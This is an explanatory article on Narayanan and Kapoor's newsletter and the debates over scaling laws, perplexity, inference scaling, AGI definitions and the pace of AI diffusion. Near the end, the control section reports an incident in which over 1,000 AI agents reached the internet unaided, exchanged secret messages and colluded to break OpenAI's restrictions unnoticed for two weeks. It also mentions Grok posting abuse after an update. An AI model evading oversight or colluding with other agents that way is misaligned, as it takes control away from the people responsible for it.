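# AI Snake Oil on scaling, AGI and the pace of AI progress

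## The newsletter, its three main posts and the basics of scaling

*AI Snake Oil* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. Since September 2025 it has been called *AI as Normal Technology*. Three of its posts, from June 2024, December 2024 and May 2025, discuss the pace of AI progress and artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People dispute what AGI means, but a common definition is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Many in the AI industry expected to reach AGI by scaling, which means building larger models with more data and computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that scaling would be enough, and later doubted that reaching AGI would matter in the way people suppose.

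### From present-day products to the medium term

Narayanan leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed Narayanan as a faculty associate and Kapoor as an affiliate.

The newsletter began with narrower targets than AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the *AI Snake Oil* project as calling out "dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now", and many of the older posts fit that description. One, from November 2022, covered a tool that Toronto used, with bad results, to predict when a public beach would be safe. Others covered shoddy uses of machine learning in science and a British algorithm for matching livers to transplant patients. Their book, also called *AI Snake Oil*, came out in September 2024 and includes a chapter on AGI.

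The first of the three posts, *AI scaling myths* (June 2024), appeared a few months before the book and argues that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Six months later, after press reports that the leading companies had run into trouble with their next models, much of the industry changed its mind about scaling. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, replies that it was too early to declare scaling dead and that the sudden reversal showed how little industry leaders' forecasts should be trusted. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) called it the most insightful essay on AI in a long time.

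In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the pair's long essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is minor. It mainly predicts that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because a new method has to become a usable product, and people and organisations then have to adopt the product and change how they work. Economists call that last, slow part diffusion. A sequel, *AGI is not a milestone*, was published in May 2025. It argues that AGI marks no sudden break in the nature of AI systems or their effects on the world, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

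The newsletter's name changed last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done, and that they would now spend more time on the medium-term future. They were expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to publish in 2027.

The three posts were therefore written before and after a shift in the authors' interests, and their theses are more independent than they may look. The June 2024 post is about whether one method will produce AGI. The May 2025 post is about whether AGI, however it is built, would change much when it arrived. Someone could think the 2024 thesis is badly wrong and still accept the 2025 one.

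Readers often assume the pair think AI does not work, and the old title probably encouraged that. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, rejected the label: "We're not AI skeptics." He put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The pair have also conceded that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title for the essay if it had conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception among technologies. "Skeptic" does fit some of their narrower views. In June 2024 they leaned toward "the skeptical view" of whether language models can do much beyond what their training data contains.

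In the 2026 defence of the framework, Narayanan said it holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents, the AI Futures Project, expect this to happen. The project is a small nonprofit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and it wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's detailed reply to the Knight essay, predicted that recursive self-improvement would begin within two to ten years and would remove most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

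### Tokens, parameters, training and inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In the web text that OpenAI researchers used for the scaling study described below, words averaged 1.4 tokens each. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

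Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training sets these parameters. The model receives a stretch of real text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This first stage, called pretraining, repeats those steps over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Developers usually add further stages, for instance to make the model follow instructions or reason at length before it answers.

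Inference is the use of the model after training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text, and inference takes roughly two per parameter for every token the model processes. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, and afterwards about 140 billion for each token it processes. Developers train a model once but run inference every time it is used, which gives them a reason to prefer small models.

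Model scaling improves a model by training it with more parameters, data and computation. Inference scaling uses more computation when the trained model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many attempts and picking the best. In 2020 and for some years after, people nearly always used "scaling" to mean model scaling.

### Loss and perplexity

To measure how well a model predicts, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position $i$:

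$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4. The negative logarithm of 1/4 is about 1.39, so the average is also 1.39, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 would also have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, which no model can reach on ordinary text because writers are not perfectly predictable.

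The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, since each can be calculated from the other. Loss is measured here in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. These measures are still used in frontier AI work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

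### The scaling law of 2020

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its training computation. It is a curve fitted to experiments, with no agreed theory underneath. The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as each ingredient grew, provided the other ingredients were not holding it back. For computation, with the model size chosen as well as possible for each budget, the curve was

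$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computation spent on training and $C_c$ is a constant. In other words, the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$.

Because the exponent is so small, the loss falls slowly as computation grows. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. To halve the loss, computation has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, about a million. The table below applies the paper's fitted constant. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations a second.

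| Training computation (petaflop-days) | Loss from the formula (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls by a larger percentage. The first tenfold step cuts the loss by 11 percent and the perplexity by 25 percent.

The million-fold figure shows how flat the curve is, but it is a poor forecast, partly because it is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a curve to runs that all processed the same amount of text between parameter updates. Its exponent was 0.057, which would lower the factor to about 190,000, though they recommended 0.050 for predictions. They also did not expect the curve to hold that far. Text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, so the loss has to level off somewhere, and they estimated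 that their formulas would break down by around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. A model that started at one petaflop-day would reach that limit long before its loss had halved.

### The revision of 2022

The exponent of 0.050 is now a historical result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached a different conclusion about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used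 the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the results of training on less text look worse than they could have been.

They then tested the advice. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests and needed less computation to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that others have since also found that parameters and training text should grow roughly equally. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers now often use far more to get a small model that needs little computation at inference.

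Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the floor into the formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model of the text would have, and the other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. Increasing scale shrinks those two terms but does not change $E$.

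If both exponents are about 0.35, a value used in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), and model and data grow together, ten times the computation removes about a third of the loss above the floor. That sounds much better than 11 percent, but the two figures are measured from different starting points, and it isn't obvious which matters more. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the distance to the floor might be more meaningful, and that even a small reduction in it could significantly improve quality.

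Both formulas predict the loss, and neither has a term for what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues left to later work the question of whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They thought the smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability. Researchers came to use the term "emergent ability" for an ability that larger models show and smaller ones do not. Narayanan and Kapoor based their first objection on the gap between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities.

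## Why the authors doubted that scaling alone would produce general intelligence

In *AI scaling myths*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave several independent reasons why making language models bigger might stop being worthwhile. They did not claim to know when the trend would end, writing that developers might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left" or might already be done. They compared scaling with processor clock speeds in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s, which stopped rising once manufacturers decided that more speed was not worth its cost.

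### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Scaling laws describe perplexity, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no comparable regularity guaranteeing that models would keep gaining new abilities. They also had reason to expect a plateau. If language models mostly learn tasks that appear in their training data, more data stops helping once it adds no new tasks. They called the evidence for this incomplete, but noted that models did poorly on benchmarks that test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks.

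A common reply is that many sudden jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy per token, that rises to 11 percent, and at 95 percent, to 60 percent. The test score appears to jump even though accuracy per token climbs steadily, so a researcher who tracked the smoother measure would notice the ability developing before the jump. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this in a footnote, but doubted that anyone could easily find such a measure for tasks that combine several skills.

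The question came back in November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with losses on web text.

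Pachocki treats perplexity as a measure of general intelligence, but the proposal supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the narrower point that perplexity doesn't predict which capabilities will appear. Pachocki expected transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes that passage and raises a practical problem: Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

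Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses everything a model gains after pretraining. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. The capability score combines many benchmarks and is Anthropic's in-house version of an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains.

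| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 by adding a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits that stage with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

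Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. They still favoured a perplexity limit as one measure among others.

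Perplexity is nonetheless a fair guide to a model's average performance. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters. Perplexity before reinforcement learning and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch's index. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise therefore holds better for particular abilities, which remain hard to predict, than for overall ability.

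### The supply of data

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise was that companies already used all the readily available text, and that more would become increasingly expensive, particularly once copyright holders wanted payment. One hoped-for source was YouTube, which has 150 billion minutes of video. If all of it were non-stop speech at 150 words a minute, it would contain 22.5 trillion words, or about 30 trillion tokens. But much of YouTube is music, still images and game footage. If a tenth of it has usable speech, 3 trillion tokens remain. Filtering out nine tenths of those would leave 0.3 trillion, compared with the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.

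The speaking rate and both fractions are illustrative, though Narayanan and Kapoor expected filtering to remove at least 90%. The exact values don't matter much, since even 30 trillion, an impossible total, would only triple Llama 3's training text.

Two months later, in August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated a far larger total supply of data. It put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens with duplicates removed, roughly 30 times the largest known training set. If model size grew in proportion, as Hoffmann's team recommended, that would support 900 times the computation. Images, audio and video might triple the data. Epoch expected electricity and chips to run short before data did, and judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, or four orders of magnitude, whereas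 Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for perhaps two.

The two positions are closer than they look from those numbers. Epoch examined what was technically possible and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, and Narayanan and Kapoor had called scaling a business decision.

Since then, the supply of computing power has kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Individual training runs have grown more slowly, at least at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. That is under five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. Epoch's trend of fourfold growth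 a year would have meant a 256-fold increase over four years.

Kaplan attributes the progress more to better algorithms than to larger runs. If he is right, a data shortage did not stop progress, but Anthropic's progress did not come mainly from the kind of scaling debated in 2024. The shortage may also still be ahead. Epoch thought that continued fourfold growth would exhaust web text in about five years, and *Slowdown After 2028* gives about the same date.

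### Synthetic data and self-play

Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers used synthetic data, meaning training data written by models, to fill specific gaps in mathematics, code or less common languages, and could not use it to replace human text in bulk. The one spectacular exception they knew of was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned Go without any human games. It used heavy calculation to play good games against itself, trained on those games to play better with less calculation, and repeated the process. That works because Go is self-contained and its rules determine who won. Narayanan and Kapoor expected few other domains to allow it, though they mentioned code as a candidate.

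Reinforcement learning for reasoning models has the same useful feature, because the model produces its own attempts and a checker sorts the good from the bad. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and linked the change roughly to the rise of reasoning models.

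Narayanan and Kapoor described the mechanism well but underestimated how widely it applies. The method does depend on checkable answers, but mathematics and programming are two very large fields that have them.

### Pressure toward smaller models

As a fourth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that cost, more than capability, was holding back adoption, especially for agents that call a model dozens or hundreds of times per task. Developers therefore had reason to make models smaller and train them for longer. Companies had stopped publishing model sizes, so they used prices as a rough indicator of size. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was more capable.

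GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, supported their doubts about scaling. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the model as another tenfold step in pretraining and says OpenAI then quietly retired it. OpenAI had charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

By 2026 "small" had become ambiguous, because a model could have many parameters but use only a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which only 35 billion are active for any one token. By the rule of two operations per parameter, each token takes about 70 billion operations, far fewer than GPT-3 needed. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed early versions of this design. Their observation that the biggest model was no longer the most capable does not hold for the Claude models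 of late 2026, whose capability rises with the size of the pretrained model. Fable 5.2, the largest of the four that Kaplan compared, is also Anthropic's strongest public model.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor did not think progress would stop if scaling did. They see generality as a spectrum, measured by how little effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task. An early step on their "ladder of generality" was the move from special-purpose machines to programmable computers, and the latest, as of 2024, was the language model trained to follow instructions. An unknown number of steps remain before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. They wrote that researchers on each step have been terrible at predicting how far that step would take them and what would come next.

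Reasoning models look like another step on the ladder, and they arrived within months. But Narayanan and Kapoor gave no test for what counts as a step, so anyone can reclassify a surprising success as a new step after the fact, which makes the scheme hard to refute.

### From model scaling to inference scaling

Narayanan and colleagues defended model scaling in *Is AI progress slowing down?* after the industry turned against it in late 2024. They believed that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4, because finding more data now required new ideas. But they saw several possible reasons why larger models had not appeared, including technical problems.

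That caution was justified. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply. SemiAnalysis attributes the stall to pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed, and adds that Anthropic, xAI and Google all made significant gains from larger pretraining in the meantime. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Even if the fall is real, greater scale may not be the cause, because better methods can also lower loss.

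Narayanan and colleagues predicted that inference scaling would bring rapid but uneven gains in the short term. They expected it to work best where reasoning helps and where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model that has not learned a language's idioms, for example, cannot work them out by reasoning. Early results for o1 fitted this pattern, with big improvements in mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, smaller ones in biology and almost none in English.

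In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the simplest kind of inference scaling, which is to generate answers until one passes a check. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem came with a few tests, which served as the checker. Extended versions of the benchmarks had many more tests and showed whether an accepted program really worked. They collected at least 200 attempts per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

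The ceiling follows from simple probability. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right and $f$ the chance that the checker passes a wrong one, and suppose the checker passes every right one. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If a model is right 10 percent of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 53 percent chance (0.10/0.19) of being right. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer, but they don't change that 53 percent. A model that is right 60 percent of the time does better on its first try without a checker.

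This explains why performance levels off. It even fell after about ten attempts, because Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm of bad code. A correct accepted program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and a problem with no accepted program scored zero. Easy problems tend to produce a correct program early, so the remaining problems are harder and the programs that eventually pass are more likely to be wrong. On a problem where $p$ is 1 percent, the same checker's accepted answers are right only 9 percent of the time. With a one-point penalty, each accepted answer loses about 0.8 points on average, so giving up would be better. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models facing high penalties it could be zero. With no penalty, extra attempts cannot lower the score.

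The result does not establish a general limit on inference scaling. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect, and the experiment did not cover the training that produced o1. Stroebl and colleagues also exempted proof checkers, which accept no false proofs, so $f$ is zero and every accepted answer is right.

### The Navier–Stokes proof as a test

Narayanan and colleagues had also doubted whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real-world problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). If all the agents ran throughout and each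 wrote one token a second, they produced more than three billion tokens.

The pair's doubt about millions of tokens was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics. They correctly forecast where inference scaling would work, because a formal proof is about as easy to check as an answer can be. The proof also counts against their earlier suspicion that language models can do little beyond what is in their training data.

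It is less clear how much inference contributed, because OpenAI's pretrained models had also improved that year and the agents did more than repeat independent attempts. The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

### What "alone" means

The pair's claim that scaling alone would almost certainly not lead to AGI was about model scaling. No laboratory has tested it by keeping its methods fixed and scaling as far as it could. GPT-4.5 came closest, with a tenfold increase in pretraining, and scored ten points above GPT-4o on a measure of capability. Reinforcement learning took o1 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining loss. This difference helps explain why OpenAI changed course, but one tenfold increase cannot show what the remaining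 three or four would have done.

If "scaling" includes spending more on reinforcement learning and inference, the 2024 arguments give little support for "virtually no chance", because both have gone much further than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The narrower reading is fairer to what they wrote. That claim was worth making in 2024, because many people in the industry had believed the opposite, but it now rules out very little. Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down because they think it is moving dangerously fast, find it plausible that further training can turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers without any more model scaling.

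## Why the authors say AGI is not a milestone

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the arrival of AGI would change little by itself. They were responding to a debate about o3, which the economist Tyler Cowen and others had called a kind of AGI. Skeptics usually replied that nobody agrees on what AGI means, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point. If AGI is so momentous, they argued, it should be obvious when someone has built it.

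### The comparison with nuclear weapons

AI companies often treat AGI the way the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb, as a goal that a laboratory either has or has not reached. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the bomb was a milestone. Its explosion showed everyone that it worked, and its use had immediate effects on the war and then on relations between the great powers. They do not expect AGI to be a milestone, because they think no particular level of ability separates it from earlier systems and the economy will absorb any new system slowly.

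The claim that AGI's effects will be slow matters more than the claim that its arrival will be hard to identify. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world even though nobody can name the day it began. An unclear starting point makes it hard to plan around a date, but it is no reason to expect a small or gradual change.

### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour on tests.

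In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like the aim of this definition, since a system that met it would unquestionably matter. But whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on laws and workplaces as well as software. A medical researcher's work, for example, can include experiments on people. They argue that society should not and will not let AI systems run such experiments on a large scale, so AI cannot do the whole job, however capable it is. They therefore call it a category error to use laboratory tests to judge whether a system outperforms people at work. People will find out only after AI has spread through the economy, which is too late for the definition to help anyone prepare.

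"Category error" seems too strong. Employers give job applicants sample tasks, and the results partly predict later performance. Tests of AI on realistic work could also give early, though imperfect, warning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accepted this in their September 2025 guide, and their real objection is to a single threshold for all fields. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for thresholds that make large effects possible in particular fields. They called these thresholds necessary for those effects but not always sufficient.

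Other researchers define AGI by what happens inside a system, such as whether it understands causes or learns new skills as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside mainly because they care about AI's effects. These internal properties are also hard to observe, so researchers test behaviour instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Developers keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike qualities the tests' designers had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, because it is superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others.

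Most definitions of AGI rely on test results. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train models for such exams without making anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor show how little a high score may mean by imagining a future system with o3's design that always finds the right web page and runs whatever code it needs. Language models are mediocre at chess, but this system would be superhuman at it because it would download a chess engine. It would plausibly satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks.

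The AI Futures Project objects to a related argument in the Knight essay, that intelligence is poorly defined and does not fit on a single scale. It responds with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether length or weight counts, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible measure. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

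The parody works well against the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but less well against the claim that AGI is not a milestone. In a row of machines from a toaster to a jumbo jet, each slightly larger than the last, the jet is plainly super-sized, but nobody can say which machine was the first to deserve the name, or why it matters more than its neighbour. The AI Futures Project also expects progress without sudden breaks, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. So the two camps disagree less about whether there is a clear threshold than about how fast AI will progress and how far.

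The September 2025 guide does not directly answer the parody. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI Futures Project's response "mostly talks past us", and took up its argument about forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. The project had said there was no reason to think evolution brought humans to the limit of these skills. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were comparing AI with trained teams of people who have their own computer tools, and were never talking about biological limits. They also doubt that more computation helps with forecasting as it does with chess.

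### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" for what a system can do on specified tasks, and "power" for its ability to change its environment. They illustrate the difference with a definition by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His definition begins with abilities that developers can test for, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. It then lists actions such as using the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which depend on the access and authority people give the system.

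Because people control that access, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that humanity could not stay in control once AI passed a critical level of capability. They expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary. Events have supported part of the distinction, since AI now proves famous open theorems, as Amodei's definition requires, and no sudden economic transformation followed.

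The distinction is less reassuring if a capable system can obtain access that nobody gave it. The AI Futures Project compares the pair's safeguards to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not a determined national intelligence service. Spy agencies protect their computers but also worry about their staff's loyalty. The project's writers therefore value control mainly as an early measure that gives people time to make AI systems trustworthy.

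An incident at OpenAI gives their worry some support. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident counts against the pair's statement in the 2025 guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though one breach does not make control infeasible.

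### Why they expect diffusion to take decades

Diffusion depends partly on people's habits, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly but predictably. It also depends on organisations and laws, which are much less certain to change because reform often requires many parties to agree. In the guide, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent.

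Better AI speeds up only some parts of this process. If AI did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest sectors to hold back the whole economy in a similar way. They also expect people to move to tasks that AI has not yet automated, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" would keep changing.

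Unreliability slows product development in particular. Two systems might each get 90 percent of tasks right, but one always fails at the same kinds of task while the other fails at random. The first saves a lot of labour because its users can do the tasks it fails at themselves. The second saves little because someone has to check everything it does. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, which proposes that developers measure reliability separately because it has lagged behind accuracy. A critical LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, acknowledges the reliability gap and the slow pace in safety-critical fields, though its author expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

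In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that these fields are unusually cautious and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. It was briefly withdrawn, but millions of people went on using it afterwards.

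Individuals can also adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. A doctor can open ChatGPT without the meetings, contracts and training that a hospital needs before it uses a new sepsis predictor. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Its scenario also depends mostly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption elsewhere matters little if the laboratories use AI to speed up their own research.

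Narayanan and Kapoor answered that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. The pair also cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The other survey's 76 percent is so much higher that the two surveys cannot have measured the same thing.

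Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that instant deployment probably speeds up diffusion slightly. It also makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because people must decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it.

Hours of use are an imperfect measure too. The Knight essay cited a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The AI Futures Project points out that Amazon has changed retail even though the average person spends a few minutes a week on it. A single conversation with a chatbot could shape a government's tariff policy.

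### The economic evidence in 2026

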